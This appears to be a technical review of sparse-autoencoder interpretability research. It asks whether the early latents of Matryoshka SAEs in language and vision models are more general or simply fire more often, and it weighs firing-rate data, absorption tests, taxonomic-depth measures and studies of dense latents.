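Researchers have found by direct measurement that early Matryoshka latents in language models fire far more often than late ones. The evidence that early latents are also more general is weaker, consisting mostly of examples and of tests that search the whole dictionary without recording each latent's position in the ordering.

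### Firing rates by prefix group

Bussmann and colleagues plotted firing frequency against position for a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and found that latents in the early groups fired consistently more often. They do not report the average rate for each group, but they give the L0 of each of the five prefixes: 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32. On average, a token therefore activates 22 latents from the first group and only two or three from each later group. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these values and do not appear in the paper.

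| Group | Latents in group | Active per token | Share of all firings | Average firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,304 | 22 | 69% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 2,304 | 3 | 9% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 4,608 | 2 | 6% | 0.043% |
| 4 | 9,216 | 2 | 6% | 0.022% |
| 5 | 18,432 | 3 | 9% | 0.016% |

The first group has 6% of the latents and accounts for 69% of the firings. On average, a latent in the first group fires on about one token in 100, while a latent in the last group fires on about one in 6,000. The L0 values are rounded to whole numbers, so the rates for the later groups are approximate, but the difference is too large to be explained by rounding.

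A few dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, could raise the first group's average. But they would have to account for 19 of its 22 firings for the remaining latents to fire as rarely as those in the second group.

The number of reconstruction terms that use a latent cannot fully explain the higher firing rates, although Bussmann and colleagues give it as the reason. Latents in the first group count towards five terms and those in the second towards four, a ratio of 1.25, but their firing rates differ by a factor of about seven. Two effects discussed earlier probably matter more. The loss favours frequent features for the first group, and it keeps early parent latents from losing cases to absorption. The firing rates alone do not show how much each effect contributes.

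BatchTopK selects latents by value, regardless of position, so the training procedure does not reserve 22 places for the first group. Firing frequency in such an SAE therefore partly reflects a feature's strength, because a feature that is often present but weak will often fall below the cut-off.

The pattern does not seem to require extremely frequent latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a penalty prevented high-frequency features from forming in that collection. McDougall and colleagues still found higher firing rates among the early latents they checked.

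### Sorting an ordinary SAE after training

The latents of an ordinary SAE have no meaningful order, but a researcher can sort them after training and keep only the first ones. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this method with Matryoshka training, using activation vectors from the second layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their Matryoshka SAEs had prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents.

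They sorted the ordinary SAE's latents either by firing frequency or by mean squared value over all tokens, counting a latent's value as zero when it was silent. If decoder directions have length 1, the mean squared value estimates the latent's reconstruction contribution, $p\,m^2$. Sorting by mean squared value gave better reconstruction than sorting by frequency at every dictionary size they tested. This agrees with the earlier analysis of the loss, in which a feature's strength matters as well as its frequency.

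The Matryoshka prefixes reconstructed the activation vectors better than equally long pieces of the sorted ordinary SAE. Sorting the Matryoshka latents by squared value improved reconstruction further. This is expected with fixed prefixes, because training does not determine the order of latents within each group, and the first group alone had 16,384 latents.

Peter and Søgaard also plotted mean squared value by position. It was fairly even across the ordinary SAE. With fixed prefix lengths, it formed a plateau for each group of latents, and with prefix lengths drawn at random during training, most of it was concentrated in the first latents. The loss formula predicts these shapes, and the plot is the most direct evidence that Matryoshka order in a language model follows reconstruction contribution. The plot does not separate how often a latent fires from how strongly it fires, and it does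 not measure generality.

Their ordinary SAEs also help estimate how thoroughly Matryoshka training sorts latents by frequency. With the latents ranked from most to least frequent, frequency fell approximately as a power of rank, with an exponent between 1.0 and 1.2. If the 36,864 latents of the SAE in the table followed such a law with an exponent of 1, the most frequent 6% would account for about three-quarters of all firings. The first group's actual share was 69%, so it probably contains many of the most frequent latents. The comparison is rough because the law fits poorly for the rarest latents and the SAEs come from different training runs.

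One result might seem to favour the abstraction explanation. Peter and Søgaard used Llama 3.1 70B to explain latents from examples, then used the explanations to predict the latents' values on new text. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.74 for the innermost set of latents and 0.57 for the outermost. They suggest that training with this loss tends to put the most meaningful features first.

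But a latent can be easy to explain without being general. A latent that fires only on the word "Lily" may be easier to explain briefly and accurately than one for deception. Early latents also fire more often, so training provides more examples of them, and the comparison does not match latents by frequency. The scores therefore show that early latents are easier to explain, but this could be true whether frequency or abstraction determines the order. The Matryoshka SAE also scored lower than the ordinary one over the whole dictionary.

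### The latent for female words

The best-known example of a general latent comes from the model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, but the corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents missed some of those words. Bussmann and colleagues report that a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the broad latent and separate latents for Lily, Sue and female names.

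In Nabeshima's original study, the values of the female-words latent in the 300-latent SAE had a correlation of 0.98 across the text with those of its closest counterpart in the 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE. The closest counterpart in an ordinary SAE of the same size fired only on variants of "she".

To test more than a hand-picked example, Nabeshima trained ordinary reference SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents at several places in the model. He matched each reference latent to the most correlated latent in the large SAE, then averaged these correlations. At equal L0, the Matryoshka SAEs matched the reference SAEs better than large ordinary SAEs did at most locations. The exceptions were the activation vectors before the model's first block and the output of the first attention layer.

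Both exceptions come from the start of the model, where it has done little or no processing of the text. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the vectors there mostly identify individual tokens, so there are fewer shared concepts for Matryoshka training to preserve.

Frequency would also predict the main result. Michaud and colleagues argue that a 300-latent SAE represents the features that reduce error the most. The first 300 latents of a Matryoshka SAE are trained to do much the same thing, so a large Matryoshka SAE should contain latents like those of a small ordinary SAE, whether or not these latents are general. The female-words latent fires on "she" and "her", which are common in children's stories, and on rarer words such as "aunt", "queen" and "doll". It is both broad and frequent, like the latent for punctuation marks.

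The comparison also ignored position, since Nabeshima looked for the best match among all 25,000 latents. A late latent could therefore count as a match for a latent in the smallest reference SAE. The high correlations show that Matryoshka training preserves broad latents, as intended, but not where those latents are in the order.

Bussmann and colleagues built their published trees of parent and child latents by linking a latent in a narrow ordinary SAE to a latent in a wider one if the two had similar values on the tokens where the wider SAE's latent fired. They describe the trees as targeted explorations of possible absorption and warn against reading them as a complete picture of the model.

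### Is "starts with E" an abstract concept?

The most widely used test of whether an SAE keeps its general latents looks at how it represents the first letters of words. The researcher trains a classifier on the model's activation vectors to recognise words that begin with a given letter, say E. This shows which direction the model uses for that information. The researcher then finds the SAE latents that best identify the same words. Absorption has occurred if those latents do not activate on a word beginning with E and another latent, often specific to that word, supplies the direction instead.

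The absorption rates given earlier, 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK, come from this test, which is part of *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs. In the same comparison, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. These large differences are the strongest evidence that Matryoshka training protects parent latents in a real language model.

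Whether "starts with E" is an abstract concept depends on the definition. It covers thousands of words, including "eat", "eleven" and "Egypt", so it is very general if we measure generality by counting the different words a concept covers. But these words share only their spelling, so few people would call the concept abstract in the way that deception or animal is. It would also be of little use to an auditor looking for high-level concepts.

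Starting with a particular letter is a common property. An average letter begins about 3.8% of the words in a text (1 in 26), which is four times the average firing frequency of a latent in the first group of the 36,864-latent SAE. Even if many tokens are punctuation marks or pieces from the middle of words, a first-letter feature of ordinary strength should be frequent enough to come early. A first-letter latent in the first group is therefore consistent with the frequency explanation.

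It is also unclear how many first-letter latents are in the first group. Bussmann and colleagues used all 65,536 latents in their main evaluations, so the absorption score does not depend on whether the latent for E is number 12 or number 40,000. Low absorption suggests that first-letter latents usually come before the latents for individual words, since the loss discourages absorption only when some prefix contains the first-letter latent without the word latent. But this condition also holds when the first-letter latent is in the third group and the word latent is in the fifth.

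*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which is closer to what people usually mean by generality. It uses this test to compare its own SAE design with ordinary SAEs. A similar test on Matryoshka SAEs could show whether their advantage on spelling also holds for meaning, although a concept family would still be at least as frequent as each of its members.

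Bussmann and colleagues also measured how much latents have in common by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. If many latents contain the same parent direction, the second SAE can reconstruct them well from a few shared parts. At the largest dictionary size, it explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but 42% for a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka latents therefore share less, probably because the common directions have their own latents and no longer have to appear in every child latent. Such directions would be both general and frequent, since each one is present whenever any of several narrower features is.

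### What narrow and wide SAEs recover

A prefix resembles a narrow SAE, so evidence about the effect of width also suggests what early latents are likely to be. The largest recent study of width, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), supports a role for frequency. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained ordinary SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million text embeddings from two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. They did not train any Matryoshka SAEs.

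Their theory assumes that each embedding is a sparse sum of fixed features. They prove that, under suitable conditions, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_{(j)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain feature $i$, $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the $j$-th most frequent feature, and $C$ is a constant. Feature $i$ must be common compared with the total frequency of the features that rank too low to get a latent. As the SAE grows, this total shrinks, so rarer features meet the condition.

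The condition depends only on frequency because the theorem assumes that all features, when present, have magnitudes in the same range and with similar distributions. A rare feature therefore can't compensate by being exceptionally strong. The theorem resembles the result of Wang and colleagues on ordered SAEs in this respect. A second theorem covers parent features with two children each. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has a latent for the parent and one for each child, and the required size depends on the parent's frequency.

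To test the theory, Peng and colleagues checked which latents of a narrow SAE had a close match in every wider one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 73% of decoder directions had such a match for Gemini and about 69% for Nemotron. More prevalent latents were more likely to persist in this way. In SAEs with between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 82% of the time for Gemini and 82% to 92% of the time for Nemotron, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

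Their measure of prevalence is the share of texts on which a latent's value exceeds the median positive value for the whole SAE, so it depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. A latent that fires strongly could count as more prevalent than one that fires more often but weakly. The finding therefore fits an ordering by reconstruction contribution about as well as an ordering by frequency.

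Latents were also more likely to match between SAEs trained on different collections of text if they were common in both collections. This supports the idea that an SAE with limited capacity represents whatever is common in its training data. Generality could still have some effect, because Peng and colleagues did not compare broad and narrow latents of equal prevalence.

### Parents and children at different widths

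Peng and colleagues then tested their prediction about parents and children on three sets of labelled concepts.

| Dataset | Inputs | Parent and child categories |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter beginnings |
| Cities | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| GBIF | names of 123,495 species | 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families, 43 genera |

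For each category, they used half of the data to choose the latent and threshold that best identified that category, then calculated the latent's F1 score on the other half.

Every level of every hierarchy scored best, on average, at one of the two largest widths, 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This contradicts a simple version of the idea that narrow SAEs hold general concepts and wide ones hold specific concepts. If extra width only replaced general latents with specific ones, continents and kingdoms should have scored highest in narrow SAEs.

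Some parent latents did get worse before they got better. The table shows how the latent for words beginning with "a" changed in the Gemini SAEs. Each figure is the share of words with the given beginning that activated the latent.

| SAE width | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

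At a width of 2,048, separate latents had replaced the "a" latent on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each combined the direction for its own prefix with a smaller amount of the direction for "a", as expected from absorption. At a width of 131,072, the parent "a" and its children each had their own latent.

The narrowest SAE, with 512 latents, appears to show hedging. Peng and colleagues treated the directions in the widest SAE as the true features and expressed the narrowest SAE's "a" latent in terms of them. It contained 0.91 of the direction for "a", 0.11 of "as", 0.08 of "ab", 0.03 of "ap" and 0.02 of "ah". The one-latent calculation predicts that a parent latent in a narrow SAE will contain small, unequal parts of its children, as this one does. The paper does not compare these amounts with how often each beginning occurs in the training texts, so it is not known whether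 they follow frequency.

In the original runs, SAEs with up to 4,096 latents could use only 32 active latents per input, while the two largest could use 128. When the smaller SAEs could also use 128, the parent was no longer temporarily lost. Peng and colleagues suggest that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting, and that large ordinary SAEs with a suitable limit may reduce the need for designs such as Matryoshka. They tested embeddings of whole texts, so it remains open whether the same holds for the activation vectors inside a language model.

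The cities dataset shows that a parent concept can be missing even when its child is present. No SAE reliably detected the continent when the input was only a city's name, so the input also had to include a question asking which continent the city was in. A continent feature can therefore be rarer than mentions of cities suggest, and counting concepts in labelled text would overestimate its frequency.

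None of these three tests compares general and narrow concepts of equal frequency. Testing whether breadth helps a concept get a latent would require knowing each category's frequency in the 90 million training texts and its number of species.

Peng and colleagues also looked for hierarchies without using labels. In the largest Gemini SAE, they found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one usually fired whenever the other did, and also fired on many other texts. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Their procedure required the parent latent to fire more often than the child, so it cannot find a general latent that is rarer than its own special cases. But the results show that an SAE can have latents at several levels of generality even if its latents are not ordered.

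A hierarchy found in this way may not match human categories either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the structure in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* from which inputs activate which latents, and they caution that it need not reflect what the concepts mean to people.

### From position to generality

Researchers have measured how often the latents at each position fire, but have only inferred how general they are. In narrow ordinary SAEs, researchers have found latents that look general, such as one for female words. Early Matryoshka latents have to work without the later ones, so they should resemble the latents of a narrow SAE and therefore be general too.

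The description of narrow SAEs as general is the weak point, because it relies largely on people reading examples, and the most persuasive examples are frequent as well as broad. The advice to users in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which announces a set of SAEs for Gemma models, has the same ambiguity. It predicts that the method will be much better at finding "general, high-frequency concepts like parts of speech". A part of speech such as noun is both broad and frequent, as is punctuation mark, so a latent for it in the first group would fit either explanation.

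Even if the latents in the first group were general, the order would not show which later latents belong under which early ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) criticizes earlier hierarchical designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on this point. The latents in those designs are separate units, so a researcher has to work out the relations between them afterwards.

Grandien and colleagues found that researchers have not agreed on what makes a hierarchy of latents meaningful, and that most evaluations rely on illustrations. Adapting their abstractness score to text and averaging it within each prefix group would give a first measure of how generality varies with position, but a fair comparison would need latents that fire about equally often.

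Existing benchmarks could provide some of the missing data with little extra work. Bussmann and colleagues tested their SAEs on 35 labelled distinctions in text, concerning professions, sentiment, languages, computer code and news topics. For each distinction, they selected the single most informative latent and measured how well it classified the texts. The paper reports the accuracy, but not the position or firing frequency of the selected latents.

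## Do early latents match the upper levels of known taxonomies in image models?

Early latents match the upper levels only loosely. In a test on wildlife photographs, the first 16 latents of a Matryoshka SAE were about one taxonomic level more general than the rest. But they did not correspond to kingdoms and phyla, and the test did not control for frequency.

Labelled image collections are useful here because people created their taxonomies independently of the SAE. A researcher can look up the lowest group in the tree of life that contains all of a latent's images. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared vision models with the taxonomy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found hierarchical structure. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic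 Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared a taxonomy with the positions of latents in a Matryoshka SAE.

### The iNaturalist test

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people upload pictures of wildlife. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (Van Horn, Cole and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set of 2.7 million of these photographs, covering 10,000 species.

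Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 1,536 latents on embeddings of iNaturalist photographs. They set the prefix lengths at 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most and found the lowest common ancestor of every pair, meaning the most specific taxon that contains both species. For a ladybird and a stag beetle, this is the order of beetles. The pair's depth is 1 if this ancestor is a kingdom, 2 for a phylum, 3 for a class, 4 for an order, 5 for a family, 6 for a genus and 7 for a species, or 0 if the two belong to different kingdoms. The latent's depth is the average over its 120 pairs, so a low depth indicates a general latent.

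The last column of the table gives the average similarity score, discussed below.

| Group | Latents added | Corresponding level | Average depth | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | kingdom | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 13 | phylum | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 53 | class | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 290 | order | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1,177 | family | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that taxonomic depth is correlated with Matryoshka level, and that the Matryoshka hierarchy can therefore align with a human one. The correlation across the five groups is 0.81, but the second group, rather than the first, is the most general, and groups 3 and 4 have nearly the same depth.

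### What depth would random images have?

The paper gives no baseline, but the image counts that Van Horn and colleagues report are enough to set limits on one. The expected depth of a random pair is the sum, over the seven levels, of the probability that both images belong to the same taxon at that level:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{depth}] = \sum_{k=1}^{7} \Pr(\text{same taxon at level } k)$$

About 54% of the images show animals, 43% plants and 3% fungi, so two random images share a kingdom with probability 0.47. They share a phylum with probability at most 0.32 and a class with probability at most 0.27. The published counts cover only eleven broad groups, such as insects, birds and plants, so the probabilities for lower levels are unknown. The expected depth, meaning the average number of levels a pair shares, would be 0.7 if no pair shared an order and no two plants or two fungi shared a phylum.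 It would be 1.9 if each of the eleven groups were a single genus. The 4,271 plant species clearly don't all belong to one genus, so the true value is probably close to 1.

Latents in all five groups, even the early ones, respond most strongly to images that are much more closely related to each other than random images are.

They are also too specific to be latents for kingdoms, at least by this measure. By the same calculation, a latent whose top images were a random sample of animals would have a depth between 1.7 and 2.7, but the first group averages 3.33. The latents in the last group are too general to be latents for families, since a latent for a single family would have a depth of at least 5 and that group averages 4.06. The averages of all five groups lie within 1.14 levels of each other, although the groups are supposed to correspond to levels from kingdom to family.

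### How much the depths can show

The first group has only three latents, so one latent can change its average a lot. If one of them had been 1.3 levels more general, the first group would have had the lowest average, and average depth would have increased with every group. The reversal between groups 1 and 2 is therefore weak evidence against an ordering by generality. Pooling is more reliable, and it gives an average depth of 3.0 for the first 16 latents and 4.0 for the other 1,520, which is the difference between a class and an order.

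Using only the top 16 images may make the early latents look more specific than they are. A latent that fires on 1% of the training images fires on about 27,000, so the top 16 are a tiny and unusual sample. Suppose a latent fires on all animals but slightly more strongly on beetles. Its top images could all be beetles, which would give it a depth of at least 4. Hedging would have this effect, because it adds larger parts of common children to the parent latent.

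Averaging over pairs can also make an incoherent latent look like a general one. If eight of the top 16 images show one species of bird and the other eight show one species of moss, 56 of the 120 pairs have depth 7 and the rest have depth 0. The average is 3.27, about the same as for a latent that represents a class of animals.

Frequency is a more basic problem, because how often a latent fires and how many species it covers are almost the same quantity in this training set. The set has between 152 and 300 images of every species, so a latent that fires on 1% of the images must cover at least 90 species. A latent that comes early because it fires often will therefore also cover many species.

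Taxonomic height can still differ from frequency, because some branches have many more species than others. Fungi are a kingdom but account for only 3.4% of the images, while insects and birds, which are classes, account for 24.7% and 15.4%. If position followed taxonomic height, a latent for fungi would be in the first group, alongside animals and plants. If it followed frequency and all the features were equally strong, insects and birds would come before fungi. By the earlier formulas for reconstruction contribution, the fungi feature would have to be about two and a half times as strong as the insect feature to come before it. Pach and colleagues do not report what the first three latents represent or how often they fire, so we cannot tell from the published averages which prediction is right.

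### Similarity as a measure of specificity

The averages in the table's last column increase with every group. They are values of the similarity score $s_m$ defined earlier, which Pach and colleagues introduced as the monosemanticity score. It uses all the images on which a latent fires instead of the top 16. (The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. They cannot have calculated it that way, because a koala latent with their reported score of 0.9 would have to fire on almost every image.)

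The score agrees fairly well with human judgement when differences are large. In one study, 71 participants saw the top images of two latents and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Their choices matched the score in 79% of cases overall, but in only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1. The average scores of the first three groups are within 0.03 of each other. The first and last groups differ by only 0.18, and people agreed with the score 66% of the time when two latents differed by 0.1 to 0.2.

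A latent with no clear concept also scores low. In the paper's main experiments on ImageNet, single entries in the activation vectors of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored about 0.01. These entries respond to unrelated things such as mobile phones and rulers. The first group's score of 0.06 on iNaturalist could in principle be low because its latents also lack a clear concept.

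The two measures also disagree about the first group, which is more specific than the second group by depth but the least specific of all by similarity. Dense latents could explain this. A latent that responds most strongly to one class of animals but fires weakly on many other images would have closely related top images but a low average similarity. Neither "general" nor "specific" describes such a latent well.

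The lowest score in the last group, −0.05, also suggests that at least one of the last latents is very rare. If a latent fires equally strongly on $n$ images, their average similarity cannot be below $-1/(n-1)$, so this latent must have fired on only about 20 images, or had most of its total value on about that many. The lowest score in the first group is 0.04, which sets no such limit.

### Requirements for a hierarchy

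Grandien and colleagues listed seven requirements that any hierarchy of latents would have to satisfy. They then built hierarchies from the latents themselves rather than starting from a biological taxonomy.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | each latent represents an understandable concept |
| Hierarchical abstractness | a child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | the children of one parent are related |
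| Activation implication | the parent is active whenever the child is |
| Activation dominance | the parent is usually at least as strong as the child |
| Frequent refinement | an active parent usually has an active child |
| Conditional correlation | the parent is stronger when its children are stronger |

Three of the measures matter most here. The abstractness of a pair is 1 if the parent has a lower similarity score than the child, and 0 otherwise:

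$$s_{ha}(p,c) = \mathbf{1}\big[s_m(p) < s_m(c)\big]$$

Activation implication is the share $s$ used earlier to bound the parent latent's firing rate:

$$s_{ai}(p,c) = \Pr(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$$

Conditional correlation compares the parent's value with the value of its strongest child, over all images on which at least one child is active:

$$s_{cc}(p) = \rho\Big(a_p(x),\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c(x)\Big)$$

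Here $A$ indicates whether a latent is active, $a$ is its value, $C(p)$ is the set of children of parent $p$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation.

Six SAE designs were trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of captioned web images. DINOv2 was itself trained on images without text. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents. The designs included a Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of 96 to 6,144 latents, MP-SAE, and an ordinary TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active per input. Two others were H-SAE, which gives each parent latent its own fixed set of 16 children, and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of latents.

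The sixth design, from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), is also called a Matryoshka SAE, but it nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. For each image, a small set of the strongest latents must reconstruct the embedding alone, and so must successively larger sets. Any latent can be among the strongest for some image, so this design has no early latents and its results give no evidence about position.

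Grandien and colleagues built a hierarchy by linking two latents if one was active for at least 90% of the other's activity, weighted by value. They then removed very small groups and latents with too many children. This table shows the results for CLIP.

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or below | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 0.62 |
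| Matryoshka, nested prefixes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 0.60 |

The SAE with nested prefixes had the smallest hierarchy of the three, and almost all of it had only two levels. Its similarity score was not far above 0.4, the average for random pairs of CLIP embeddings. Its abstractness score was also close to chance, meaning parents were more abstract than their children in only about half of the pairs. Grandien and colleagues conclude that nested prefixes reduce absorption, but that the latents that fire together are mostly abstract and have no clear order of abstraction.

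This fits poorly with the usual description of Matryoshka SAEs but does not refute it. The hierarchy includes only a sixth of the latents, and Grandien and colleagues did not report whether the parents came from earlier groups than the children. Small differences between two scores near the random level may also be noise.

The low similarity score does not seem typical of all Matryoshka latents. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on CLIP's output and averaged the score over the whole dictionary. Measured with a CLIP model, the average was 0.61 for both the Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Their SAEs had 20 active latents per image instead of 64, and in a separate comparison, more active latents lowered the score. The number of active latents and the selection of latents for the hierarchy could together account for much of the difference.

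H-SAE shows that imposing a hierarchy does not make the parent latents general. Its abstractness score was near zero, so the children were almost always less specific than their parents. Many of the children had no recognisable concept.

### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues use conditional correlation to detect soft absorption, in which a parent latent stays active but weakens as its child gets stronger. For example, a tennis latent might be strong on a picture of a court and weaker on a close-up of a racket, where the racket latent is strong. A measure that records only whether latents are active would miss this.

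The average conditional correlation was above zero in every design, so parents and children usually rose together. But in every design, a substantial number of parents had a negative correlation. Both Matryoshka designs did better overall than the ordinary SAE on the measures of joint activity.

The Matryoshka loss offers a possible reason. In the comma example, silencing the punctuation latent raises the first prefix's error from 1 to 2. If the latent's value is instead a fraction $\varepsilon$ too low, the error is

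$$1 + \varepsilon^2$$

An activation that is 20% too low adds only 0.04 to the error, while a latent that fails to fire adds 1. The loss therefore strongly discourages ordinary absorption but does little to prevent mild soft absorption.

Some of the effect may come from the image model instead of the SAE. Grandien and colleagues centred and normalised the embeddings before training the SAE. If this makes all the vectors about equally long, a vector with a larger child component must have a smaller parent component. For example, if the two directions are orthogonal and the total length is 1, the parent component falls from 0.95 to 0.60 as the child component rises from 0.3 to 0.8. An SAE that reproduced both components perfectly would then show a negative correlation. They attribute the difficulties mainly to SAE training because the trends were the same for CLIP and DINOv2, but they normalised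 both sets of embeddings.

Soft absorption also complicates tests based on top images. It removes images with a strong child from the top of the parent's list, while hedging moves images with common children towards the top. An early latent's 16 strongest images therefore depend on both what it represents and which effect is larger.

### Does firing often make a latent look abstract?

The similarity score is an average, so for the most part, firing more often doesn't automatically lower it. If it did, early latents would look abstract merely because they are frequent.

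Unlike Pach and colleagues, Grandien and colleagues give a formula that also pairs each image with itself, and such a pair has a similarity of 1. For a latent that fires equally on 20 images, the minimum for inclusion in Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies, these pairs make up 5% of the total and raise a score of 0.40 to 0.43. The effect is negligible for a latent that fires on thousands of images.

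Very frequent latents also face an upper limit. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on a share $p$ of all images, and let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the image vectors, scaled to length 1. Then

$$s_m \le \frac{\lambda}{p}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, for example, a latent that fires on half of the images cannot score above 0.2, because half of a varied collection cannot all look alike. A latent that fires on 1% of the images has no effective limit on its score. Frequency therefore partly explains low scores for dense latents, but not for most others.

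The Matryoshka hierarchy provides some evidence that latents that fire more often do not always have lower similarity scores. A parent latent must be active most of the time that its child is active, so it usually fires about as often as the child or more often. Yet parents had lower similarity scores than their children only about half of the time.

Grandien and colleagues checked their abstractness score against the ImageNet taxonomy, using category membership in place of a latent's activity. The parent category had the lower similarity score in 94% of parent-child pairs. This confirms that the score usually falls as one moves up a branch, but much of the result follows from averaging. A parent category contains the images of all its children, so its average similarity cannot exceed the weighted average of the similarities within its children, counting each image's pair with itself. An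 invented parent category of koalas and trucks would also pass this test, since its images would be less alike on average than images of koalas alone or trucks alone.

The check also doesn't separate the score from frequency, because it compares only categories on the same branch, where the higher category always has at least as many images as the lower one. Comparing fungi with insects in the iNaturalist collection would be a better test, because fungi are the higher category but have fewer images.

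## Are the most frequent latents general concepts?

The most frequent latents mostly do not seem to represent general concepts. Researchers have sorted some of these latents in language-model SAEs into six classes. Only one class, whose latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words, clearly represents a general concept. The others track things like the distance from the start of a sentence or the model's uncertainty about the next token. This suggests that firing often does not make a latent general.

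### What dense latents represent

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly studied SAEs with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, and also trained some of their own on Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. None of these was a Matryoshka SAE.

Dense latents seem to come from the language model's activation vectors rather than from SAE training. Sun and colleagues took the dense latents of an SAE for the model's last layer, removed the subspace they span from the activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

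Many dense latents form antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score each latent $i$ by its best match among the other latents:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\text{sim}\big(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_i, \mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\cdot \text{sim}\big(\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_j\big)\Big)$$

The score is near 1 when both cosine similarities are near −1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both halves of an axis. An axis like this can represent a quantity that has a value on every token, such as position in a sentence. Counting kinds or measuring height in a taxonomy makes sense only for categories, not quantities.

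| Class | What the latents track | Is it general? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a text, paragraph or sentence | no, it is a quantity with no kinds under it |
| Context binding | a main topic of the current text, different in each text | unclear, since there may be no fixed concept |
| Entropy | for some of them, the model's uncertainty about the next token | no, it describes the prediction, not the text |
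| Letter-specific output | the first letter of tokens that the latent makes more or less likely | by number of words, but not by meaning |
| Part of speech | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | yes, by number of kinds and by height in a grammatical taxonomy |
| Principal component | the direction in which activation vectors vary most | no recognisable concept |

The similarity score used for image models would not help here, because almost any dense latent would count as abstract.

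Sun and colleagues put latents in the entropy class if they align with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. At the last layer, this class made up 40% of the dense latents, and letter-specific latents made up about 20%. Removing some of the entropy latents changed how spread out the predictions were, but removing others had little effect.

The part-of-speech latents are the best evidence for a link between frequency and generality. Whether a token belonged to any of the four word classes predicted their firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Narrower categories such as verb predicted it less well.

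Context-binding latents are harder to judge. They fire on long stretches of text, but what they track changes between texts. A pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent of a pair while it wrote a continuation, then used another language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, 2% to 5% of the judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore mark whichever topic is current. They could also represent some very abstract property that nobody has managed to describe, which would make them general.

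The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

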